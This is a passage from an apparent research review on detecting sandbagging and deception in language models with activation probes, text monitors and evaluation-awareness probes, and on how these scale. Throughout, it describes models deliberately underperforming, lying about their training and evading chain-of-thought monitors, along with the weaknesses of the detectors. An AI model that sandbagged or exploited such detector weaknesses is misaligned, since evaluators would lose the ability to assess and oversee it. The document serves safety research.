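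The corrected rate, 73.2% instead of 96%, comes from the role-playing test set, so it does not show how many sandbagged answers a correctly set threshold would catch. The error does not affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change the catch rate.

A more basic limitation is that the model in the sandbagging test is told to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, according to *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025). The high AUROC is therefore evidence about prompted sandbagging, and the prompt may account for much of that score.

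### The instruction and other telltale text

A language model uses earlier text to predict later text, so the activations at each token carry information about what came before. An instruction to answer wrongly can therefore leave a trace in the activations at every token of the answer. If only the sandbagged half of a test contains such an instruction, a probe could get a perfect AUROC by detecting that the prompt asked for deception, without any information about whether the model complied.

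The honest and deceptive examples used to train a deception probe usually differ only in the prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan and colleagues cut off each training statement before the word that would make it true or false, as in "The blue whale is the", and pair the same statement with a prompt asking for honesty and a prompt asking for deception. The probe therefore learns to predict which prompt the model saw.

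Researchers hope that the probe detects the state of mind the prompt induces. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that probes detect an intention to deceive, since the choice of facts makes little difference to their performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, varying the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. The prompts explained a similar share, 71.0%, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

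The experiment shows that the probes aren't tied to facts about whales. But a probe that recognised the wording or topic of the instruction would depend on the prompts just as heavily as one that detected sandbagging. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where the instruction doesn't match the behaviour, such as a model that ignores an instruction to fail, or one that fails on purpose without any instruction.

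Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested the dependence on text more directly, using probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In their tests, the system prompt or the chain of thought often revealed the behaviour. When they filtered out this evidence, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

They also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probes had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and the bias probes had 0.58, compared with 0.74. The sandbagging result is barely better than chance, and evaluators most need a probe when a model sandbags without saying so.

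The filtering experiment is clearer evidence that probes rely on text than the model organism result, because the model organisms also differ from the prompted models in other ways. Fine-tuning may have changed their activations or taught them to fail automatically, without any intention that a probe could detect. The score of 0.51 therefore doesn't prove that probes can't detect intent, but it does make the 0.89 poor evidence that they can.

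Boxo and colleagues point out that filtering out this kind of text is already standard practice in tests of monitors that read a model's output. Otherwise, a monitor could detect sandbagging just by reading the instruction to sandbag. A comparison that filters the text for the monitor but not for the probe would give the probe an unfair advantage.

Reliance on text can't be the whole explanation, though. Cooney and colleagues had used system prompts to create models that assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. They then gave the same prompts to ordinary models, so that the instruction to hide something was now in the prompt. A probe built to Apollo's design still had a balanced accuracy close to 50%, so it had learned to detect something narrower than a request for concealment in the prompt.

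Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the model's answer when someone asks whether it lied, had a balanced accuracy of 85% on the same prompted models but did worse when the behaviour came from fine-tuning. They think fine-tuning probably caused the drop, since the behaviour was the same in both cases. The fine-tuned models had no instruction for the probe to read, but fine-tuning can also disturb activations in ways unrelated to lying.

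### Traces of fine-tuning

Researchers can fine-tune a model to sandbag without an instruction, but then the probe may learn to recognise fine-tuned models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training on a narrow task leaves strong traces in a model's activations. If the sandbagging examples all come from a fine-tuned model and the honest ones from the original, a probe can separate them perfectly without detecting sandbagging.

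In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, to fail maths word problems when the prompt contained a tag indicating an external audit. In the first version, the tag cut the model's accuracy on these problems from 54% to 2%, while its scores on multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic hardly changed.

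A probe trained to separate this model from the original scored well, with an AUROC of 1.0 even on a later version trained on different wrong answers. But it also flagged nearly all examples from two harmless models, which Soopal and colleagues had fine-tuned in much the same way but without the sandbagging. The rates were 99.0% for one model and 99.5% for the other.

The team trained eight more models, from several developers, to fail when the audit tag appeared. With the prompt they used to test detectors, the tag did not trigger the failure, and accuracy changed by −10.0 to +4.5 percentage points. Probes trained against the original models still gave all eight average scores of at least 0.979. With the slightly longer prompt used to check the models after training, the tag cut accuracy by 40 to 84.5 points. The probes therefore gave high scores to models that could sandbag but were not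 doing so at the time.

### Why the control must match

Soopal and colleagues rely on the established principle that, when testing a probe, the control should differ from the test case only in the property of interest. For a sandbagging model, the control is a harmless model fine-tuned from the same original, with the same method and questions but with correct answers.

A simplified model shows what this achieves. Let *h* be the original model's activation on some question. Suppose fine-tuning adds an effect *f* common to all training on such data, an effect *r* peculiar to one training run, and, in the sandbagging model, an effect *s* of the sandbagging itself. The two fine-tuned models then have these activations:

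sandbagging model: h + f + r₁ + s

harmless model: h + f + r₂

A probe trained against the original model can use any part of *f* + *r₁* + *s*. If *f* is large, the probe will flag harmless fine-tuned models too. Training it against the matched harmless model cancels *f* and leaves *s* + (*r₁* − *r₂*). This is a large improvement, but the probe can still separate the two models using *r₁* − *r₂*, the chance differences between their training runs.

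This is consistent with Soopal and colleagues' results. On one matched pair, a probe trained to tell the two models apart reached an AUROC of 1.0 and flagged at most 1.5% of the harmless model's examples. On three new pairs, trained the same way from different random starting points, its AUROCs were 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The first two scores are so far below 0.5 that the probe must usually have ranked the harmless model's examples above the sandbagging model's.

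They then trained probes on four pairs at a time and tested each probe on a fifth pair. Under criteria set in advance, a probe passed a test if its AUROC was at least 0.9 and it flagged no more than 10% of harmless examples, and the method needed to pass four of the five tests. It passed one. On one held-out pair, the probe flagged 65.5% of the harmless examples. Adding two more kinds of harmless model to the training data raised the number of passes to two.

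One of those harmless models changed the format of its answers when the audit tag was present, with little effect on its accuracy. Soopal and colleagues tried four probes on it, and two flagged the reformatted answers. Those two probes seem to respond to a change in behaviour when the tag appears, whether or not the change is sandbagging.

The evidence from these failures is limited. One of the five sandbagging models barely sandbagged, so testing on it was not very informative. The probes trained on four pairs had AUROCs of at least 0.762 on the fifth, much higher than that of the probe trained on one pair, so training on more runs may help. A three-billion-parameter model that has learned to insert mistakes when a tag is present may have no intention to fail, in which case *s* would be little more than a reaction to the tag.

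Still, the lesson about controls applies to other kinds of detectors. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested lie detectors that used a numerical summary of the model's text instead of its activations. These detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could distinguish one model's honest answers from another's.

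Matched controls are harder to get in a real audit. A developer could fine-tune a harmless counterpart to a small model organism in minutes, but a model that learned to sandbag during its main training has no such counterpart. The developer could use earlier versions of the model or related models as controls, but they would differ in many other ways. Testing a probe on harmless models can at least show how often it raises false alarms, which is one reason to include them in auditing games like the one Taylor and colleagues ran.

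Soopal and colleagues also found that a text-only detector can drop from near-perfect to near-chance performance once an attacker adapts to it. They did not train any model to evade the probes.

### Different kinds of deception

A probe that detects an intention to deceive may still detect the wrong kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and concealment. They trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses by Gemma 2 9B.

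The standard probe, trained on Apollo's prompts, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single best probe on their validation data raised this only to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On some datasets the choice hardly mattered, while on others it mattered a great deal:

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
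| A game in which the model is told to convince someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Questions from the MASK benchmark that pressure the model to lie about facts it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |

For sandbagging, the standard probe performed only slightly better than chance. Prompts about concealment worked best, which makes sense because a sandbagging model conceals an ability. But their AUROC of 0.657 means that the probe ranks an honest answer above a sandbagged one about a third of the time. This score is also far below the minimum of 0.96 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported across their test sets, which included sandbagging. They used a much larger model, and each model wrote its own responses, so the difference has several possible causes.

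The specialised probes' figures are also somewhat inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing all the results. With that many probes, one will usually do well by luck. To check, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the advantage is partly real. They also generated new examples of each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the best three for only eight.

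Some of the 16 types of deception seem to share an internal signal, but no single signal seems to cover them all. Probes for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, false alarms, forgery and tricks gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of about 0.85. Concealment belonged to a looser group with bluffing, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and lying under pressure, where the average correlation was 0.53. The probe for counterfeiting did not fit into any group.

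One example shows why it is hard to say what the probes detect. The system prompt casts the model as a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before two fatal crashes, and the model truthfully says yes. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A simpler possibility is that it responds to the instruction to leave things out, which is in the prompt whatever the model answers.

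They also trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Nine of the ten had AUROCs of at least 0.993. The activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly within a dataset. But it could be a quirk of how the dataset was built, which wouldn't help a probe detect a new kind of deception.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. This may not help with every model. Cooney and colleagues trained probes of Apollo's design on the more varied prompts and tested them on prompted lies by 31 models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 84% to 81%, with large gains for some models and large losses for others.

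### Recognising a test

A model that sandbags for its own reasons presumably has to notice that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and some have trained probes to detect it.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for evaluation awareness in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. To build their most useful probe, they asked the model questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, filled in "yes" or "no" as its answer, and took the average difference in activations between the two. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

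They then applied the probe to the datasets Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used to test deception probes. It classified 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts and all of the insider-trading prompts as tests. Conversations containing deceptive answers also tended to look more like tests than those containing honest ones. A deception probe could therefore also mistakenly detect whether a conversation looks like a test, because that would help it separate the two classes.

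But probes for evaluation awareness have confounds of their own. Researchers often train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by having another model rewrite ordinary requests as exam questions. She compared a standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, with a "paired" probe trained on test and non-test prompts in both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

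| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary user requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting exam layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the probe's output. The paired probe did much better, which suggests that varying the format in training can remove this confound. However, Devbunova tested it on the same four kinds of prompt used to train it. It might have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark, or the style of the model that did the rewriting, without learning what a test is. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test.

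Labelling examples by whether the model recognised a test is also difficult, much as labelling is for deception probes. A prompt can come from a benchmark without the model noticing, and asking the model afterwards may give it the idea. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

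In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to supply the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 90.8% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, but in 7.7% of answers to real users' messages. It never appeared on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, unless the researchers changed the system prompt. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers.

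Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes and two other methods of reading activations on this model, using activations from before the sign appeared. None could reliably predict the sign, even though the model was mostly reacting to obvious cues. They had fitted the probes to the original model so that none could learn what the sign meant. This was sensible, but it means that changes from fine-tuning may have contributed to the failure, as they did in Soopal and colleagues' experiments.

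Even a perfect detector of evaluation awareness would not detect sandbagging, because a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MMLU identified the question as a test question 34.5% of the time, which is not evidence of deliberate underperformance. A model can also underperform without recognising a test, either because its prompt tells it to or because it is holding back on real work.

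Nguyen and colleagues tested whether evaluation awareness causes prompted sandbagging. Llama answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when told to sandbag. They then tried to undo the sandbagging by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations as it answers. They measured success as the share of lost accuracy that came back:

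recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Briefly stating in the prompt that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many parts that people can try to interpret, recovered up to 25%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so some of the effect may have come from simply disturbing the model.

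Nguyen and colleagues suspect that Llama's sandbagging did not depend on its representation of being tested, since the prompt had already told it to fail. A model that underperforms selectively without being told to might depend on that representation much more, and their experiment can't rule this out.

They also propose a use for these probes that doesn't depend on detecting sandbagging. An AI agent could rewrite test prompts until the probe no longer classified them as tests, making it harder for a model to know when to hold back. Devbunova's results suggest this needs care, because an agent using a standard probe might do little more than remove the multiple-choice layout.

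## Whether detection improves as models grow more capable

As AI systems advance, models get larger, evaluators give them harder tasks, and the models may behave more strategically, for example by working out which tests to fail and what an honest failure would look like. People who say that a detector "scales" may mean any of these changes. A probe could do better on larger models but worse on harder tasks, or do well on both and still miss a model that plans its failures carefully. Most experiments have compared models of different sizes that were instructed to lie.

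### From quiz questions to hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute varied both the model and the task in early work that Bloom and Cooney wrote up in July 2025. The researchers began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and mostly multiple-choice tests on science, general knowledge, cybersecurity and hazardous topics. They prompted the model to imitate a very weak model, and counted an answer as sandbagged only if it was right without this prompt and wrong with it. They were surprised that even this small model failed subtly, and its transcripts rarely contained obvious signs of sandbagging.

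Probes trained on short chats about honest and dishonest people did consistently well on these tests. A second AI model that read the transcripts did worse, especially on tests where Llama's normal score was low. It seemed to solve the easy questions itself and treat wrong answers as suspicious, which doesn't work on questions it can't solve. The comparison favoured the probes, though, because the team hid the sandbagging prompt from the second model, while the activations could still carry traces of it.

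The team then moved to InterCode CTF, a set of 78 hacking exercises in which the model uses a Python interpreter and a command line to find a hidden string, the "flag". This required a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which solved 46% of the exercises. The original prompt did not make the larger model sandbag consistently when it reasoned before answering, so the researchers wrote a blunter one with instructions to do every task "very very badly". The model's score fell to 26%. Some failures were blatant, such as submitting "Fake flag" as the answer. More often the model did part of the work, or wrote an arbitrary string to a file called flag.txt, then later read the file and submitted its contents.

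On these transcripts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.97 when the team averaged the token scores and 0.99 when it took the maximum, compared with 0.74 for the AI model that read the chain of thought. With the threshold set on ordinary chat, the maximum-score probe flagged 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and 2% of the harmless ones.

However, only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging. Of these, 15 were caught (88%), with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 99%. Bloom and Cooney also warn that the result was sensitive to how they set the threshold.

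Hacking exercises are harder for a probe partly because honest attempts include so many failures. After many failed attempts, a model may write code that it expects not to work, and the probe sometimes fired on such code. In one harmless transcript, the model came across a file described as "incorrectly redacted", and the probe fired whenever the file came up again. A long transcript has many places where a stray high score can occur, so the team became interested in asking the model a follow-up question and probing its short answer instead.

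The harder task did not fully explain the difference between the two models. The researchers also compared them on simple multiple-choice questions, with no written reasoning and with the original prompt, which worked on both models in this setting. The AUROC was 1.0 for both. But on the 70B model, the honest and sandbagged scores were much closer together and both had shifted, so a threshold of zero no longer separated them.

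The team suggested that related features may overlap less in larger models, so that the training data has to pick out the right one more precisely. The two models may also differ for reasons unrelated to size, and comparing only two models can't show which explanation is right.

A probe's threshold can fail even when a developer only updates the model and keeps the old probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied this with probes that flag harmful prompts. Checking how well the probe still ranked prompts missed most of the damaging updates, but measuring the false-positive rate at the actual threshold on trusted harmless prompts caught most of them. An evaluator who carries a sandbagging probe from one model version to the next should probably also remeasure its false-positive rate at the threshold.

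Later evidence on long tasks is more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested larger probes on AI agents that pursued a hidden task while working on an ordinary one, and every probe scored far higher on the bigger models in each family than on the smallest. These results show that detection improved with model size and worked on harder tasks, but they provide little evidence about strategic behavior because the agents were instructed to pursue the hidden task.

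### The same small model, trained to sandbag

The institute's researchers also fine-tuned four sandbagging versions of the 8B model. They trained two to behave as if they had received the sandbagging prompt, and two to copy the answers of a one-billion-parameter model. Within each pair, one model sandbagged only when the input contained a trigger phrase, while the other sandbagged unless the input contained a password.

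Probes worked well on the model that had learned from prompted sandbagging and needed a trigger to sandbag. They did worse on the others, although not uniformly. Neither model size nor task difficulty had increased, so the difference must have come from how the researchers produced the sandbagging.

Bloom and Cooney offer a plausible reason. A model that follows a sandbagging prompt sometimes reaches the right answer, writes "Oh wait" and then argues for a wrong one. A weak model almost never does this, because its wrong answers are real mistakes. Training on the sandbagging transcripts might therefore teach a model something like deception, while the weak model's transcripts might only teach it to be wrong.

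The probe's scores also became harder to interpret. In one sandbagged transcript, the probe did not fire when the model gave its final answer, "D". The team speculates that the model had reasoned its way to D and then, in effect, forgotten that the reasoning was dishonest. In other transcripts, the score rose while an honest model explained why a wrong option was wrong.

### Prompted lies across 31 models

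Cooney and colleagues ran a much broader test in June 2026, with 31 open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They compared four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge. GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not its system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- An Apollo-style probe, which averages its score over the tokens of the answer, as in Apollo Research's original work.
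- The researchers' own did-you-lie probe, which reads only the model's "yes" or "no" to that question.
- An unrelated-questions classifier. After the model has answered, the researchers ask it 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the topic, and record how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" on each. A logistic classifier then works from those 50 numbers. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

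To train the did-you-lie probe, the researchers asked each model which country a famous city is in. Different prompts told it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. A "no" when asked whether it had lied could therefore follow either an honest answer or a lie.

The main test used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers asked each question again with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty and one of 64 encouraging a lie, which gave about 5,000 responses. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. Every detector except the judge had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat.

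Capability here means a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. The researchers compared it with each detector's balanced accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation. This puts the models in order by capability and again by how well the detector works on them. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, with no ties,

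ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the four detectors, ρ ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, and all four correlations were statistically significant. Detection of prompted lies therefore did improve with capability, but some of the individual results fit the trend poorly. The table gives balanced accuracy for a selection of models:

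| Model | Capability index | Apollo-style probe | Did-you-lie probe | Unrelated questions | Chain-of-thought judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
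| Qwen 3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Both probes did about as well on Llama 3.3 70B, which is near the bottom of the index, as on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study. Capability also differs from size, since Qwen 3.5 4B scores well above Llama 3.3 70B on the index with a fraction of the parameters because it is newer.

The judge's trend probably has a simpler cause, which is that some models give it more reasoning to read. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out long reasoning before they answer, and at least 0.85 on all but one of the other models. Nobody had told these models to keep their lies out of their reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues warn that more capable models may become better at doing so.

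The probes also remained far from perfect. After extensive tuning, the best detector on GLM-5.1 that did not read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. A detector with that accuracy could be useful in an audit alongside other evidence, but it is not accurate enough to support a confident claim about what the model believes.

Detection may improve somewhat with capability, partly because follow-up questions work only if the model can report on itself. Cooney and colleagues asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging and related training. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special fine-tuning, wrongly confessed on three of them, for example by agreeing that its developer had trained it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrongly confessed on six. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no such mistakes. Gemma 3 27B ranks below Llama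 3.3 70B on the capability index, so the model family seems to matter too. Since many public model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, some of the poor results on them may reflect that model's inability to report what it learned in training.

### Trained lies at one size

The results changed when Cooney and colleagues moved from prompted lies to trained ones. They built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. Four are variations on an existing set: avoiding help that could harm animals, giving uncritical praise to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers, inventing citations about AI safety, and self-promotion over rival models. Two involve assuming the user's gender, and the last is sandbagging on maths.

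To make the maths sandbagger, the researchers wrote a system prompt telling the model to reason as an expert mathematician would, work out which mistake would look most plausible, and give a wrong answer without mentioning the plan. They collected responses under this prompt and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses, so that it would behave this way without instructions.

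The detectors were tested on what these models say about themselves. For example, the maths sandbagger might be asked whether it underperforms on maths questions in English, which it denies. Control questions cover behaviours the model doesn't have, so denying them is honest. The test therefore measures whether a detector can catch a model lying about its sandbagging, not whether it can catch a deliberately wrong answer, which is harder to label.

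The table compares median results on the trained organisms with those for prompted lies by the same two Qwen models before this training:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

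At its chosen threshold, the Apollo-style probe was barely better than guessing, although its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores contained some useful information. The did-you-lie probe had the same median AUROC, so much of its lead in balanced accuracy may come from a better-placed threshold. Even with the best possible threshold, neither probe would have come close to its results on prompted lies.

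The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, down from 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies by the two original models. Part of its advantage comes from how the researchers verified beliefs, because they kept only responses whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

The earlier comparison with prompted versions of the gender models suggests that fine-tuning caused the did-you-lie probe's decline. It also suggests that the Apollo-style probe detected this type of lie poorly whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it.

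All 13 organisms have 27 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether trained lies become easier to detect in larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on some of these organisms with larger probes, though only 0.63 on the maths sandbagger. They also tested only one model size. The training recipe may also make detection easier than in practice. Cooney and colleagues expect models trained on prompted responses to still resemble prompted models in some ways, and think lying that emerged during ordinary training could look quite different inside the model.

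### What becomes easier to read in larger models

The most precise measurements of how model size affects detection concern simpler properties than lying. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, that had not been trained as chat assistants. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones, using pairs that differ only in the relevant fact. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps.

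They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million training examples, the error fell with model size along a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. For the Qwen 2.5 family on true and false statements, *A* was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, so halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large. The measured error fell from 0.18 on the smallest model to 0.056 on the largest.

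Probes on larger models also needed fewer labeled examples. The probe on the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while the probe on the 72B model needed about 240. The same kind of law held across all six tasks and five model families, but the gains varied. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral 3.

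This is good evidence that larger models' activations contain more information that a probe can use. But larger models also encode more facts, including who served in which part of the military, and that alone could explain much of the improvement on true and false statements. The models were processing statements they were given, not generating their own. Wu and Wei also tested each probe on new examples from the same dataset as its training data, so the law does not predict how well a probe will detect an unfamiliar kind of deception.

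### A change of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined how deception probes perform when the test conditions change. It used four similarly designed Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to give a false answer. Linear probes trained on these answers had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every size.

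Kumar then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as to write like a pirate, a five-year-old or a robot, and applied the same probes. In a separate test, Kumar trained probes on one of three deception datasets and tested them on another. The last column of the table gives the average over the six possible combinations.

| Model size | AUROC, original style | Average AUROC, eight new styles | Average AUROC, other datasets |
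|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.532 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.545 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.575 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.418 |

The probes became more fragile as models grew from 4B parameters upwards, and they did no better than chance on the largest model. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully. The original probes may have relied on small differences in tone between honest and deceptive answers, which disappear when a model consistently writes like a pirate. The 1B model imitated the style poorly, so some of those differences remained.

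Training the probes on more varied examples seemed to stop detection from worsening with model size. Kumar added answers in four of the eight styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the decline was entirely due to narrow training data.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because Kumar also changed layers for this second experiment, probing the 34th layer of the 27B model instead of the 27th. At the new layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 for the original probe. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and the varied training data accounts for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. The collapse on the largest model may be due more to an unlucky choice of layer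 than to size. That is somewhat reassuring, but both layers had looked excellent on the original data, so an evaluator with only that data could not have seen the problem coming.

### Lies that failed

In Kumar's study, between 29% and 41% of responses to the deceptive prompt still contained the correct answer, depending on the model. These responses can be used to test whether the probe detects false answers or the deceptive prompt itself. Suppose the prompt asks for a false answer about the capital of France and the model says "Paris" anyway. A probe that detects false answers should give this response a low score, like an honest answer, while one that detects the prompt should give it a high score, like a successful lie.

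The probes performed almost equally well on successful and failed lies, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.998 respectively on the 27B model and 0.998 and 0.999 on the 4B model. So the probes were not responding to whether the answer was false. They may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but Kumar thinks it more likely that they recognised the prompt. The AUROC was already above 0.98 within the first fifth of each model's layers, which also fits a signal from the prompt.

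If the probes are detecting the models' instructions, the near-perfect scores from 1B to 27B parameters show only that models across that range represent their instructions clearly, which is unsurprising. The improvement across 31 models is open to the same doubt, because a more capable model may represent an instruction to lie more distinctly.

Kumar found a similar pattern when testing probes across datasets, which included role-playing scenarios and questions from the MASK honesty benchmark as well as the factual questions. Every probe was almost perfect on the dataset it was trained on. But at 27B, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of only 0.147 on the MASK questions, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset did not help on average.

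Kumar argues that different kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The averages in the table are weaker evidence for this than they might seem, because transfer was poor at every size, improved slightly up to 12B, and fell clearly only at 27B. They do show that using a larger model did not make a narrow probe more general.

Kumar also planned a fourth dataset on sandbagging, which would include an example only if the model answered correctly under an honest prompt and wrongly when told to underperform. At most one example met both conditions at each model size, so Kumar dropped the dataset, and the results across the four sizes don't cover sandbagging. The questions may have been too hard for the smaller models, or the prompt may have been too weak.

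### More strategic models

More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on four model families and found that the signal for evaluation awareness grew with model size, roughly following a power law. This could mean that larger models recognise tests more often, or just that they represent the features of a test more clearly, including superficial ones such as layout. If recognition improves, models could choose more carefully when to sandbag, but evaluators would also have a clearer signal to look for.

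Knowing about a monitor can also help a model evade it. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a chain-of-thought monitor in one experiment missed 16% to 36% of successful sandbagging when models knew about the monitor, compared with 2% to 6% when they did not.

With larger or more capable models, researchers have mostly measured gains in separating prompted lies from honest answers, or false statements from true ones. They have not found that thresholds become more reliable. Cooney and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the improvement extends to lying that comes from training. To answer it for sandbagging, researchers would have to train the same behaviour into models of several sizes, build a harmless counterpart for each, and run the probes on both the deliberately wrong answers and the denials. Even then, the models would be failing because researchers had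 trained them to, and the activations might differ in a model that had arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning.

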